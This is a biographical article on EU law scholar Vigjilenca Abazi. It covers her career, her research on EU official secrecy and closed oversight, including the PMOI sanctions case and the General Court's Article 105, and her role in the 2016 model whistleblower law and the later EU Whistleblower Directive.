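# Vigjilenca Abazi: EU law scholar of official secrecy and whistleblower protection

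## Legal education and academic posts

Vigjilenca Abazi is a scholar of European Union (EU) law who specialises in official secrecy and the legal protection of whistleblowers. She joined Maastricht University in the Netherlands in 2015 and is now Lecturer in Law at the Dickson Poon School of Law, King's College London. She is best known for a 2019 book on how the EU keeps official secrets, her part in writing a model EU law on whistleblowers in 2016, and her analyses of the whistleblower law that the EU adopted in 2019. She also co-founded and directs the European Whistleblowing Institute, an education, research and policy body. In her staff profile, King's credits her with "pioneering the field of EU whistleblower law".

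Four EU institutions matter to her work. The European Commission proposes laws and checks that member states apply them. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of national ministers, can amend the proposals, and in most fields both must agree before a law passes. The Court of Justice interprets EU law and decides disputes about it, including cases the Commission brings against member states. A directive is an EU law that sets results each member state must achieve through its own legislation. A whistleblower is someone who reports or discloses wrongdoing they learned of through work. The famous cases involve state secrets, but Abazi told Legal Dialogue in 2017 that most whistleblowing is far more ordinary. Her example was a nurse who reports substandard medical equipment inside her hospital.

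### Skopje, Amsterdam and New York

Abazi took her first law degree in Skopje, North Macedonia. The fullest account of what followed is Maastricht University's *I'm standing on the shoulders of many people*, an interview from shortly after she won a research prize in 2020. It relies on her own recollection and gives few dates. She traced her choice of law to volunteering with the Red Cross as a teenager, when she found that helping people one at a time did not satisfy her and saw law as a way to change things on a larger scale.

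Abazi had hoped to take a master's degree at Maastricht, but the programme she wanted had no scholarships. The University of Amsterdam offered her one, and she enrolled in its one-year master's in International and European Law (LLM). A few weeks into the course, a professor presented her paper on human rights to the class as a model, then offered her a job as a student research assistant. Later that year, another professor she worked for urged her to apply for a doctoral post. She was 22, and says she would not have thought herself ready without that encouragement.

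The University of Amsterdam's register of graduates lists her as *V. Abazi, 1988*, which gives her year of birth. In 2017 she said she had studied government secrecy for seven years, which puts the start of her doctoral work at about 2010. Her subject was EU classified information, which the EU institutions mark as secret because disclosure could harm the Union or its member states. She recalled that few people took much interest in it until Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, leaked documents about mass surveillance in 2013. She then received invitations to speak, including one from Harvard Law School.

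During these years she also lectured on EU law at Amsterdam, gave guest lectures there in European criminal law, and supervised bachelor's and master's theses on data protection, freedom of expression and intelligence cooperation in Europe, according to an early Maastricht University staff page, *Vigjilenca Abazi (V.)*. She was therefore already working on data protection, now one of her main teaching subjects, before she finished her doctorate.

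In 2014 she went to Columbia Law School for about a year as a Fulbright Scholar, and taught as a volunteer at public high schools in Brooklyn and the Bronx. When she returned to Amsterdam, she had eight months to finish her thesis before a September 2015 deadline. Maastricht then advertised a postdoctoral post with an early start. She applied and agreed to begin in June, which left her five months for the thesis instead of eight. For nine weeks she worked in the library every day from eight in the morning until six in the evening. She handed in the thesis on a Friday and started in Maastricht the following Monday.

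Abazi received her doctorate from the University of Amsterdam on 11 December 2015 for her thesis, *Secrecy and oversight in the European Union: the law and practice of classified information*. Deirdre Curtin supervised it, with Christina Eckes as co-supervisor. Oxford University Press published a book based on the thesis, *Official Secrets and Oversight in the EU*, in 2019.

### Maastricht, with periods at NYU and Yale

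Maastricht promoted Abazi to assistant professor after about a year, around the middle of 2016. King's describes the post as tenured. In May 2016 she presented the model whistleblower law at the European Parliament, as Maastricht University reported in *Dr. Vigjilenca Abazi presents at the European Parliament the draft directive*. She was also a visiting researcher that year at the European University Institute, a postgraduate university in Florence. By 2017 she was research coordinator of the Centre for European Research in Maastricht (CERiM), a role she had given up by the time of the later interview. CERiM draws on both the law faculty and the faculty of arts and social sciences, and *Vigjilenca Abazi*, an entry in Maastricht University's research database, lists her under both branches of the centre. The entry also links her to two other university bodies, the Maastricht Centre for European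 Law and Studio Europa Maastricht.

She kept her Maastricht post while spending long periods in the United States. The first was at New York University (NYU) School of Law, where the Jean Monnet Program lists her among its Emile Noël Fellows for 2017–18. Her project there examined a problem that much writing in favour of whistleblowers overlooks. According to the Jean Monnet Program's *Vigjilenca Abazi*, whistleblowing makes institutions more transparent but can badly damage the privacy of people who appear in the disclosed material. She defines a claim to privacy as a claim to control who has access to one's personal domain. A disclosure takes that control away, and the harm grows as organisations store more personal data in digital form. But society also needs disclosures, because official secrets are multiplying and many important decisions are made behind closed doors.

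She planned to build a framework that treats privacy and transparency as dependent on each other, and to test it against practice by interviewing people involved. She applied it to the EU and its member states, though she expected it to be useful elsewhere. Her example in the Legal Dialogue interview was leaked documents that name journalists in a country where the press is not free. Publishing those names can put the journalists at risk without telling the public anything it needs to know. On this view, the importance of a disclosure's topic does not justify releasing everything in the file.

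Abazi then did a second LLM, at Yale Law School. She said she had been so young during her first master's degree that it had almost passed her by, and she wanted to do another on her own terms. She also wanted to write better, because she thinks academics have a duty to make complicated findings understandable to everyone. At Yale she won a place on a course in American foreign policy taught by former secretary of state John Kerry, and was the elected representative of the LLM students.

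Abazi probably earned her Yale degree in the academic year 2018–19, though her biographies do not give the year. The Jean Monnet Program did not mention the degree when it introduced her as a fellow for 2017–18, but the author biography for her 2019 book, reproduced in LoveReading's *Vigjilenca Abazi*, does. A biography from the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank, says she co-founded the European Law Association at Yale Law School in 2019, which fits with her being a student there that spring. On its own, the Maastricht interview could suggest an earlier date, because she mentions Yale straight after her promotion.

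She seems to have returned to Yale later as a resident fellow of the Information Society Project, the law school's centre for law and technology. The date is uncertain, but two biographies suggest it was after 2019. LoveReading's lists her NYU and Columbia fellowships but not this one, and Worth's *Dr. Vigjilenca Abazi*, a speaker biography from after her 2020 prize, calls her "affiliated at Yale Law School". She now sits on the Yale Law School Executive Committee, an alumni body. According to Yale Law School, it has about 200 members and meets twice a year. She is also admitted to practise law in New York.

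Abazi moved to King's sometime between 2025 and May 2026, but King's gives no start date. In June 2025 she published *Reflections from the European Whistleblowing Conference* (2025) under only her European Whistleblowing Institute title, so it is unclear whether she was still at Maastricht by then. She is a lecturer at King's, which at a British university is a regular academic post at roughly the grade of a Dutch assistant professor, so the new title does not mean a step down.

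### Grants, awards and the Stella mentoring organisation

Abazi's largest award by value is a €250,000 Veni grant, which she received in 2018 from the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research, the national funding body. Veni grants pay for early-career researchers to develop their own ideas, usually over three years. According to Maastricht University's *VENI grant for Dr Vigjilenca Abazi*, her project concerned the legal position of whistleblowers in the EU and aimed for conceptual clarity and workable policy solutions. The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, so the law was taking shape while she studied it.

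In 2020 the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) gave Abazi an Early Career Award in the domain of behavioural sciences, social sciences and law. The Academy created the award, which comes with €15,000 and a work of art, in 2019 and gives at most twelve a year, three in each of four broad domains. Maastricht University's *KNAW Early Career Award 2020 for Vigjilenca Abazi* attributes the award to her research on whistleblowing, which combined law with political science and political theory, and to her public lectures, workshops, and efforts to open education to girls and women.

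According to Maastricht University, winners may spend the money on anything that benefits their research career. Abazi wanted to use part of it to free up time to work with whistleblowers through an advocacy organisation in Washington that had accepted her as a senior international fellow. Most of her work until then had dealt with laws and institutions, and she thought researchers needed to know more about the people those laws are for. She wanted to use the rest to help young academics from vulnerable backgrounds, among whom she counted herself.

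The most recent of the three honours came in 2024, when the Obama Foundation selected her as one of 36 leaders from Europe, according to King's. The foundation's *Vidjilence Abazi* (the foundation's spelling of her first name varies) lists her in the 2024–25 group of a programme for emerging leaders who have shown a commitment to the common good. The foundation selected her in her role as director of the European Whistleblowing Institute, while she received the two Dutch awards as a researcher.

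The foundation also links her experience of growing up in the region to Stella, a non-profit organisation that she co-founded in 2017. Stella pairs girls and women in the Western Balkans with mentors who support them in higher education or their careers. It had 100 mentors within three years, according to a second staff page, Maastricht University's *Vigjilenca Abazi (V.)*. King's reports a nomination for the Simone Veil Prize of the French Republic. The work seems to have continued without depending on her. The United Nations' *Teodora Mileska*, a profile of an educator in North Macedonia, describes a Stella Network, apparently the same organisation, that runs a mentoring programme in the country's schools. Abazi explains Stella by saying that many people helped her, including, by her account, her professors at Amsterdam, and that many girls have no such help.

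### Teaching and current research

At King's, Abazi teaches subjects including data protection, cybersecurity and algorithmic transparency, and takes on doctoral students. Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. Algorithmic transparency concerns how far people affected by an automated decision, or those who supervise the organisation that made it, can find out how the system reached it. She has also held visiting professorships in North Macedonia, at the South East European University, and in Asia, at the University of Tokyo and the National University of Singapore.

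King's lists her research interests under three headings. In law and technology, she studies data protection, algorithmic transparency and the legal consequences of digital infrastructure. In EU law and governance, she studies transparency, accountability and civil society's role in shaping and enforcing EU rules. Her research on whistleblower protection includes comparisons between legal systems. She was already on the editorial boards of the *Journal of European Integration* and the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* when she went to NYU in 2017, and she has also served on those of the *European Constitutional Law Review* and the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*.

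In the Maastricht interview, several years before she moved to London, Abazi explained how technology relates to her early work on the secret files of EU institutions. Lawyers traditionally treat state power and private power as separate matters, but she thought that the two were now mixing and that the most important power had become hard to see. Her example was Facebook, with its two billion users. With such a company, as with classified documents, she asked how outsiders can hold an organisation to account when it controls the information they would need to judge it.

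She has linked this concern to her own history. She grew up in an ethnic minority in North Macedonia, and in the same interview she described a life shaped by war, ethnic tension and discrimination. She also said how liberating it was to live in a society that did not hold her identity against her. She said this background fits her research because she believes in holding power accountable, and because law can protect people by securing accountability and transparency.

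## Research on official secrets and oversight in the EU

Abazi's thesis and first book are about how parliaments, courts and ombudsmen can check executive power when they have to ask the people they are checking for permission to read secret files. In her University of Amsterdam thesis, *Secrecy and oversight in the European Union*, Abazi (2015) asked whether and how the EU's rules on official secrets restrict democratic oversight and fundamental rights. She examined the rules and who had written them, and interviewed forty people about how the rules work in practice, including EU officials, members of the European Parliament (MEPs), experts and activists. Her supervisor, Deirdre Curtin, had given her own 2011 inaugural lecture at Amsterdam on EU secrecy.

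Abazi's main finding in her doctoral thesis was that executive bodies designed the EU's secrecy rules and kept their discretion over who receives official secrets, according to Maastricht University's *Vigjilenca Abazi defends doctoral thesis*. Parliament and the courts adopted their own confidentiality rules, which restrict public debate and fundamental rights but leave the executive with the final say over disclosure. Abazi also found that much of the system developed through administrative practice, outside the EU treaties. The thesis and her 2019 book, *Official Secrets and Oversight in the EU*, draw on the same forty interviews.

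### Classification and the originator's consent

EU classified information has four levels, which depend on how much damage an unauthorised disclosure could do. The European Commission (2015) uses these tests, and the Council's are equivalent:

| Level | What unauthorised disclosure could do |
|---|---|
| EU Top Secret | Cause exceptionally grave prejudice to the essential interests of the EU or a member state |
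| EU Secret | Seriously harm those essential interests |
| EU Confidential | Harm those essential interests |
| EU Restricted | Be disadvantageous to the interests of the EU or a member state |

All four tests require an official to predict harm, and two well-meaning officials can disagree about the same page. Abazi treats this as one source of over-classification, which means marking information as secret unnecessarily or at too high a level. She identifies self-protection as another, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that bureaucracies keep their knowledge secret to shield it from criticism. The extent of over-classification is hard to establish because nobody can check every classified document, and interviews cannot settle it either.

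The originator of a document is the EU body, member state, foreign state or international organisation under whose authority it was created or brought into the EU's structures. The Commission's implementing rules, *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2019/1961* (2019), distinguish the originator from the drafter, who writes the text. A member state that hands a secret file to the Council remains its originator, and the Council may not declassify or release the file without that state's consent.

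Governments want this rule because they are reluctant to share intelligence if they lose control of it afterwards, but it also makes oversight harder. Abazi points out that when several institutions hold a secret together, an outsider needs the consent of all of them, and most secrets in a body as interconnected as the EU are of this kind. The problem has persisted since her book was published. *Trust and the Exchange of EU Classified Information* (2024) examines Europol, the EU's police agency, where absolute originator control impedes scrutiny by parliaments.

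The Council's security rules of 2013 illustrate what she means by executive design. The Council helps make laws, but it also takes executive decisions, for example on sanctions. In the preamble to the rules, it states that it should determine the framework for sharing its classified information with other EU institutions. Parliament would therefore see the Council's secrets within a framework that the Council had set, subject to any agreement between the two. In 2022 the Commission proposed a law on information security for all EU institutions and bodies (European Commission, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119*, 2022). The law would keep the four classification levels but give Parliament a vote on the rules.

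### Parliament's closed reading rooms

Parliament normally meets in public, but MEPs read official secrets in a closed reading room. Abazi described the conditions there in CERiM's *‘Inside’ the European Parliament’s Closed Reading Rooms* (2016). Staff hand out the documents at the start of the meeting and collect them at the end. MEPs may not copy or photograph anything or take notes, and the minutes may not mention the discussion.

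The practice began with a 2002 agreement between Parliament and the Council on sensitive documents about security and defence, which was meant to let MEPs do their job without the risk of leaks. In 2013 the Council extended its secrecy rules to all areas involving classified information, and MEPs began to use the rooms more often.

Abazi accepts that closed oversight can look inevitable and that other parliaments also work this way. But she objects that when the minutes omit what was discussed, the public cannot later establish what Parliament examined, or whether it examined anything. She suggests that minutes should reflect, at least in broad terms, what MEPs discussed. She also objects that the institutions built the system through internal rules and agreements with each other. The EU treaties require the other institutions to inform Parliament "immediately and fully" about international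 negotiations, but do not specify how MEPs should get access to the documents.

She bases this criticism on a distinction in her thesis between accountability and public deliberation. Overseers need detailed evidence of what an intelligence agency did to hold it to account, though getting that evidence afterwards can be enough. Citizens need to know beforehand what powers the agency has and roughly how far it uses them to debate how much surveillance they want, but they don't need the details of its operations. A reading room can therefore serve accountability reasonably well without informing public debate.

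In *European Parliamentary oversight behind closed doors*, Abazi (2016) directed much of her criticism at the European Parliament. She argued that it had fought for access to official secrets but had made no serious effort to encourage public debate or draw attention to excessive secrecy. According to Maastricht University's *Dr Abazi presents at the House of Representatives of the Netherlands*, she spoke to members of the Dutch House of Representatives on 18 May 2016 about how EU secrecy rules leave both national parliaments and the European Parliament knowing less than the governments they oversee.

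She also worried that reading rooms would spread to documents that are not official secrets. Four MEPs had asked the European Food Safety Authority for unpublished studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. They used the procedure open to any member of the public, under which a successful request makes a document available to everyone. The authority instead offered them access in a physical reading room, reasoning that the studies' owners seemed open to sharing them that way. According to CERiM, she objected that the law on public access does not provide for such a room or give a document's authors a veto.

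### What the courts may see

In the sanctions cases, judges cannot read the file either. The EU freezes the funds of organisations it lists as terrorist. Before a listing, a national authority, normally a court or prosecutor, must have taken a decision about the organisation, such as opening an investigation based on serious and credible evidence. The Council then decides unanimously whether to list the organisation, and must review the listing at least every six months.

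The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI), an Iranian opposition group, was on the list because Britain had banned it. In November 2007 a British tribunal called the refusal to lift the ban "perverse", and the ban ended on 24 June 2008. On 15 July the Council kept the group on the list anyway, based on new information from France. The group challenged this decision in the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court. The court's judgment (2008) lets us reconstruct fairly exactly who knew what.

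The PMOI learned of the French information only when the Council notified it of the decision, so it had no chance to respond beforehand. The accompanying statement of reasons mentioned a judicial inquiry opened in Paris in 2001 and further charges in 2007 against alleged members.

The judges ordered the Council to produce all the documents behind its decision, and said that at that stage they would not show the PMOI anything the Council claimed was confidential. The Council replied that France had circulated three classified documents but had not yet authorised it to show them to the court, even in confidence. It added that it knew little more than the statement of reasons contained, and did not know who the people under investigation were, only that they were allegedly PMOI members. So the ministers had extended the sanction without seeing the evidence in the French inquiry.

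In November the Council supplied non-confidential versions of the three documents, which allowed the PMOI to answer part of the case. The PMOI argued that the inquiry might concern some of its members or supporters but was not directed at the organisation. The judges found that the French documents described an investigation of individuals suspected of belonging to the PMOI and gave no reason for treating the investigation as a decision about the group. They annulled the listing on 4 December 2008, a day after the hearing.

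The court annulled the Council's decision because the Council had not given the PMOI the new information before making it, so the annulment did not rest on the secret papers alone. The court also held that the Council had infringed the group's right to effective judicial protection by withholding from the judges information that France still refused to declassify.

France appealed, and lost in December 2011. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Sharpston suggests that the Court reject France's appeal* (2011) summarises the advice of Eleanor Sharpston, whose role was to propose a solution to the judges. Even so, she did not consider France's caution unreasonable, because under the court's rules, papers shown to the judges might eventually have to go to the PMOI. She recommended new rules to deal with this.

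The General Court adopted such rules in 2015. In her 2017 interview with Legal Dialogue, Abazi seems to attribute the change to the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court. This is almost certainly a slip, hers or the editor's, because she was discussing EU sanctions and she names the General Court in her later work on the change.

Article 105 of the rules, in the consolidated text of the General Court (2024), sets out the procedure. A party that wants to rely on sensitive material gives it to the judges separately and explains why the other side must not see it. If the judges find the material relevant but not confidential, they ask the party to let them pass it on, and disregard it if the party refuses. If they find it confidential, they weigh security against the other side's right to a fair hearing and order a way to reconcile the two, such as a summary of the essential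 content. The party that produced the material has two weeks to withdraw it. If undisclosed material is essential to the ruling, the judges may rely on it only as far as strictly necessary, and must take into account that the other side could not respond to it.

Abazi and Christina Eckes, her former co-supervisor, criticised this procedure in *EU Closed Evidence by Stealth* (2018). They argued that the Strasbourg court requires a person to receive at least the gist of the evidence against them, while Article 105 lets judges rule without giving even that. They added that most member states do not permit closed evidence, and that a national court that copied the EU procedure would breach the European Convention on Human Rights. They also objected that the EU court had drafted the rules largely in private and that its president had rebuffed human rights groups that tried to comment.

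In that short piece they write as if the person would never receive a summary, although Article 105 lists a summary among the things the judges may order. Their longer journal article, *Closed evidence in EU courts* (Abazi and Eckes, 2018), is more careful. There they found a breach of the Convention where the court withholds even the essence of the evidence, and said that on other points compliance depends on how the General Court interprets its rules. This argument is easier to defend and still serious, because a right to know the gist gives little protection if it depends on the judges' choice in each case.

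Article 105 also keeps the requirement for the originator's consent. The court can ask for secret material, but if a party refuses, the rules provide only that the court formally notes the refusal. In a repeat of the PMOI case, the Council would have a safer way to show the French papers to the judges but would still need France's consent. Abazi said in 2017 that it remained to be seen whether member states would share more with the court.

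### Legitimate secrets and who decides

In her thesis, Abazi holds that a secret is legitimate when it is necessary, meaning that the aim would fail without it, and when officials can show that disclosure would cause reasonably foreseeable harm. Military plans and the location of weapons qualify, as does the timing of an arrest until the arrest has taken place.

Abazi is less sure about secrecy that protects frank discussion among officials. Its defenders say that people who have taken a public position find it hard to change their minds without looking weak, and that an audience tempts them to say what pleases it. But she cites research suggesting that closed discussion lets errors and biases go uncorrected. International negotiations raise a similar conflict, which she addressed in *EU Institutional Politics of Secrecy and Transparency in Foreign Affairs* (2017), a journal issue she edited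 with Johan Adriaensen of Maastricht University.

Abazi would leave the initial decision to classify with the officials who hold the information, because they are best placed to know what is sensitive. She accepts that some of them will abuse this power, and relies on several checks to limit the damage. Within the administration, she wants a legal presumption of openness, regular reviews to declassify documents, and scrutiny by independent bodies such as an ombudsman. She wants parliaments and courts to have access that does not depend on the goodwill of the body they are checking. She also wants citizens to know that a secret exists and what the overseers concluded about it, and to have a say in the rules on secrecy.

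Defenders of executive discretion could accept much of her reasoning and still oppose independent access. If the officials who handle a secret understand its sensitivity best, an outside body that overrules them may misjudge it. A government that expects to lose control of its intelligence may also stop sharing it, which would leave the EU less informed and no more accountable. The PMOI case gives this worry some support because France withheld information from the judges even though it was supporting the Council.

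Abazi would reply that overseers can read a document without publishing it, and that those who want secrecy have to justify it because democratic accountability depends on openness. This is persuasive as a principle, but it is harder to see how the EU would put it into practice. She suggests that constitutional provisions could guarantee independent access. In the EU that would probably mean changing the treaties, which requires the agreement of every member state, including those that most value control over their own files.

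Even a guaranteed right of access would have a gap, because someone has to know what to ask for. Abazi borrows the American legal scholar David Pozen's distinction between shallow and deep secrets. Outsiders know that a shallow secret is being kept from them and can press for it, but they do not know that a deep secret exists. The judges in the PMOI case could pursue the three French documents because the Council had told them the documents existed.

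In the interview with Legal Dialogue, Abazi asked how anyone can know that a security agency has given a parliamentary committee everything it needs. Someone who works inside the agency may know, and she argued that insiders who see an abuse of power should be able to report it to the public. She said that secrecy gives agencies the opportunity to hide abuse, but made clear that she was not accusing them of always doing so.

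Abazi did not think that every leak helps. Officials also leak for political advantage, and her thesis counts this selective disclosure among the ways they use the secrets they keep. A law that protects insiders therefore needs some way to distinguish disclosures in the public interest from political manoeuvres, and she had already tried to write such a law.

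## From a model law to the EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU can pass a law only if an article in its treaties, called the law's legal basis, gives it the power to do so. No article mentions whistleblowers. From 2013 the European Parliament repeatedly asked the Commission to propose a whistleblower law, and opponents could answer that the EU had no legal basis for one.

Abazi took up this objection in December 2015, the week before she defended her doctorate, in a legal memo for Parliament on how the EU might pass such a law. According to Maastricht University, she helped find a legal route that moved the debate from whether the EU could do it to how best to do it.

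### The search for a legal basis

She probably had in mind the route taken in the 2016 draft directive, the model law that appeared five months later. *Whistleblower Protection in the Public and Private Sector in the European Union* (Abazi, Alemanno and colleagues, 2016) relies on Articles 151 and 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allow the EU to set minimum standards for working conditions. It argues that a whistleblower's troubles almost always start at work, and that people who can report wrongdoing without fear of dismissal have better working conditions.

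Article 153 allows the EU to set only minimum requirements, which member states introduce gradually, and forbids it from holding back small and medium-sized firms. The draft easily meets the first condition because it lets states give more protection. On the second, the authors argue that small firms would gain from less fraud and corruption. This is a weak answer, since the draft makes employers of every size acknowledge reports within five working days and send data on them to the authorities.

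The authors also saw a case for Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that its internal market works properly. The EU had already used this reasoning to protect people who report insider dealing, and large differences between national whistleblower laws could distort competition in other fields too. The authors rejected the part of the treaty on freedom, security and justice because it deals with security, while whistleblowers report a much wider range of wrongdoing.

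Abazi regards whistleblowing as an exercise of free expression, but the draft law could not use free expression as its legal basis. The EU has no general power to legislate on it, as Abazi, Bartlett Quintanilla and colleagues explained in *Whistleblower Protection in the Public and Private Sectors in the European Union* (2018) when they updated the draft.

By September 2016, Parliament's own lawyers were leaning instead towards a combination of treaty articles on separate policies, according to Agence Europe's *CJEU case law to aid of whistleblowers directive*. These were Articles 91 and 100 on transport, 114 on the internal market, 192 on the environment and probably 325 on fraud against the EU. The lawyers drew on the doctrine of implied powers, under which a treaty that gives an institution a task also gives it the powers needed to carry it out. They had considered Article 352, which applies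 when the treaties provide no other power, but dropped it because every government in the Council would have had to agree.

Abazi returned to the question in 2017 with a study of the EU's various powers for the Greens/EFA group, an alliance of green and regionalist parties in Parliament that had also initiated the draft directive. The group published the study that May, during the Commission's consultation, in *Time to respond to the public consultation on whistleblower protection!* (2017). The 2018 update builds on her study and keeps Article 153, on the ground that it allows the highest level of protection for the widest range of people.

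The Commission disagreed about whom a law based on Article 153 could protect. Its impact assessment found that such a law would miss some of the people the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, wanted states to protect, according to *A Matter of Life & Death*, an article on the Commission's plans in the journal *eucrim*. This was a fair objection to the 2016 text, which covered employees, trainees, former employees and contractors. The 2018 update added board members and volunteers, and its authors said that this followed the Court of Justice's interpretation of "worker". But under the Court's definition, a worker must work for pay under someone else's direction, which most volunteers do not do.

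The Commission's choice also tied protection to reporting breaches of EU law, whereas a law on working conditions could have protected workers who report breaches of national law.

### The draft of May 2016

Greens/EFA presented the draft on 4 May 2016, during the trial of Antoine Deltour, whose leak, known as LuxLeaks, had exposed the tax arrangements of some 340 companies in Luxembourg. The title page lists seven authors: Vigjilenca Abazi, Alberto Alemanno, Pamela Valerie Bartlett Quintanilla, Janina Berg, Zita Herman, Peter Rauschenberger and Mélanie Vogel. It credits the legal argument and the articles of the proposed law to Abazi and Alemanno alone. The draft had no legal force, and Greens/EFA (2016) offered it as inspiration in a letter to the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker.

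The authors found that five of the 28 member states at the time had fairly advanced whistleblower laws. Sixteen protected whistleblowers only in part, and seven gave them very little protection or none. Luxembourg was one of the five, but its law did not cover people who went to the media.

Article 3 defines a whistleblower as any worker or contractor who "discloses, attempts to, or is perceived to disclose" information in the public interest that they learned through work. The word "perceived" extends protection to people whom employers wrongly suspect. If a hospital dismissed a nurse for a colleague's leak, she would have the same protection as the colleague.

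In her interview with Legal Dialogue, Abazi gave the example of a nurse who reports substandard equipment. She said the nurse should be able to go to the press or the local authorities if managers do not take her seriously or are deliberately misusing their power. Article 5 of the draft is more generous, allowing the nurse to choose among her managers, the authorities, members of parliament, trade unions and the media, in any order. She would keep her protection if she turned out to be honestly mistaken about the equipment. The hospital could not discipline her, sue her for defamation or take reprisals against her, and action against other people, such as her relatives, could also count as a reprisal.

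If the hospital dismissed her, Article 11 would put the burden of proof on the hospital. It would need "clear and convincing evidence" for any claim that she had been deliberately dishonest or that her disclosure had no public interest. It would also have to show that the dismissal was not in any way related to what she disclosed. An employer with a good but poorly documented reason to dismiss someone could fail this test. The argument for the test is that the employer holds the personnel files and knows why it acted, while the nurse can usually point only to the timing.

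### Trade secrets and the internal market

In June 2016 the EU adopted the Trade Secrets Directive, which helps companies take legal action when someone obtains or discloses their confidential business information. Article 5(b) contains an exception for people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" if they acted to protect the general public interest. Those who wrote the draft had cited this exception in May as a sign that EU law was beginning to recognise whistleblowing. By October, Abazi was much more critical in *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Protection in the European Union* (2016).

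She began with the definition of a trade secret, which requires that the information have commercial value because it is secret. The company holding the information is the first to judge its value, so it can claim too much. She also found the exception too narrow, because it seems to leave out wrongdoing that is likely but has not yet happened, and lawful conduct that still deserves public attention. Her example of such lawful conduct came from the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore companies, which are not illegal in themselves. But the exception lists misconduct and wrongdoing alongside illegal activity, so a court could apply it to some lawful conduct.

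Abazi worried most about the burden of proof. The whistleblower has to show both that the information reveals wrongdoing and that they disclosed it in the public interest, often against a company with far more money for lawyers. The Commission's original text also required proof that the disclosure was necessary. Abazi argued that international standards generally place the burden on the other side. She cited several, but the wording she quoted comes from Article 11 of the draft she had written with Alemanno.

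She also doubted that courts across the EU would agree on what "general public interest" means. Her example, taken from the legal scholar Tanya Aplin, was an English case about a newspaper's revelations that the chief executive of a large company had used its resources for private purposes and shared confidential information with his partner. Shareholders would want to know this, but it is less clear that the general public has an interest in it.

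Abazi argued that trade secrecy and whistleblowing both serve the EU's internal market, although one conceals information and the other reveals it. The Commission had justified common rules on trade secrets by saying that differences between national laws discouraged cross-border research and innovation. She replied that differences between whistleblower laws also harm the market, because they let insider dealing and corruption go unreported in some countries, which puts honest competitors at a disadvantage.

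This argument was useful in Brussels because it supported a whistleblower law with the Commission's own reasoning. But it does not settle whether trade secret or whistleblower protection should prevail when the same document contains both a valuable formula and evidence of fraud. The EU needed a rule for such cases, and Abazi called for a separate whistleblower law alongside the one on trade secrets.

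### From the Commission's proposal to adoption

Abazi gave evidence to the European Parliament on 21 June 2017, at a joint hearing of its legal affairs committee and its inquiry into money laundering and tax evasion. The year comes from the Parliament's hearing papers, *The EU-wide protection of whistleblowers* (2017). She covered existing law in the member states, while Frédérique Berrod of the College of Europe covered the legal basis. Abazi's slides describe national laws as fragmented and changing quickly, with recent laws in Slovakia, France and Sweden. She cited Ireland's 2014 act as best practice on reporting channels. In written replies, she noted that the Irish act does not use the word "whistleblower", and that scholars and legal systems have no single definition of it but broadly agree on elements such as the public interest.

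The European Commission published its proposal on 23 April 2018. An accompanying paper, *Strengthening whistleblower protection at EU level* (2018), cited LuxLeaks, the Panama and Paradise Papers, the Volkswagen emissions scandal and Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data. The Commission used seventeen treaty articles as the legal basis and left out Article 153. It said it aimed to enforce EU law better in areas where breaches cause serious harm and too few insiders report them.

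Several governments asked the Council's lawyers whether seventeen legal bases were acceptable. In the Council of the European Union's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2018), the lawyers recalled that a law may have more than one basis only if it pursues several inseparable aims of equal weight and the treaty procedures are compatible. They agreed with the Commission that the treaties offered no single basis for enforcing EU law through whistleblower protection across many sectors, and that proceeding sector by sector was right. But they found some of the seventeen bases unnecessary and others procedurally incompatible, which would mean moving parts of the proposal into a separate law.

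The opinion alarmed supporters because European elections were due in May 2019. At a conference in Parliament that January, speakers feared that a final agreement might not come in time, as whistleblowerprotection.eu's *Legal issues must not derail whistleblower protection law* (2019) reported. Parliament then tried to bring back Article 153 so the law would also cover reports on working conditions. The Council had cut the seventeen articles to thirteen, and talks on 26 February made little progress, according to Agence Europe's *Whistleblowers, still no European Parliament/Council agreement over legal basis*.

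The two sides also disagreed about whether whistleblowers should have to report internally first. The Commission had proposed this as a general rule, with exceptions. Parliament wanted whistleblowers to be free to go straight to the authorities. The final law allows this but encourages internal reporting where it is likely to work. Parliament approved the text on 16 April 2019 and the Council on 7 October. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, known as the EU Whistleblower Directive, is dated 23 October. Its legal basis consists of twelve treaty articles, which do not include Article 153.

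### How the adopted law differs from the draft

| | 2016 draft directive | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing covered | An open list that includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to health or the environment, and gross mismanagement by public bodies (Article 4) | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, breaches affecting the EU's finances, and breaches of internal market rules (Article 2) |
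| Burden of proof | The employer must justify any claim that the disclosure was dishonest or lacked public interest, and show that its actions were unrelated to it (Article 11) | Whistleblowers show that they made a report and suffered harm; the employer must then prove that it had justified grounds (Article 21(5)) |
| Trade secrets | Protection extends to disclosing them (Article 17) | Disclosing them is lawful if the whistleblower meets the directive's conditions (Article 21(7)) |
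| Official secrets and national security | The whistleblower must notify an independent, security-cleared body before informing the public (Article 18) | The directive leaves secrecy laws and states' responsibility for national security unaffected (Article 3) |

The adopted law falls furthest short of the draft in the wrongdoing it covers. Under the draft, the nurse needed to know only that patients were in danger, but her protection now depends on whether the danger involves a breach of EU rules. A report about the equipment in Abazi's example would probably qualify, because the EU regulates the safety of medical devices. If the nurse reported that staff were mistreating patients, she would normally have to rely on national law.

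*A Matter of Life & Death* makes this criticism of the Commission's proposal, but it also applies to the final text. Its example is Brigitte Heinisch, a German nurse who lost her job after reporting poor care in a home for the elderly and later won at the European Court of Human Rights. The drafters had cited her case as a reason for EU action, yet the directive would not have covered the kind of ill-treatment she reported. A person who reported both faulty products and ill-treatment might be protected only for reporting the products.

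The final text eases the problem. Whistleblowers qualify if they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information fell within the directive's scope, so they can keep their protection after an honest and reasonable mistake about the law. Member states may also extend their laws to other wrongdoing. Even so, a cautious employee who looks up the directive before speaking will find a long annex of EU legislation and may decide to stay silent.

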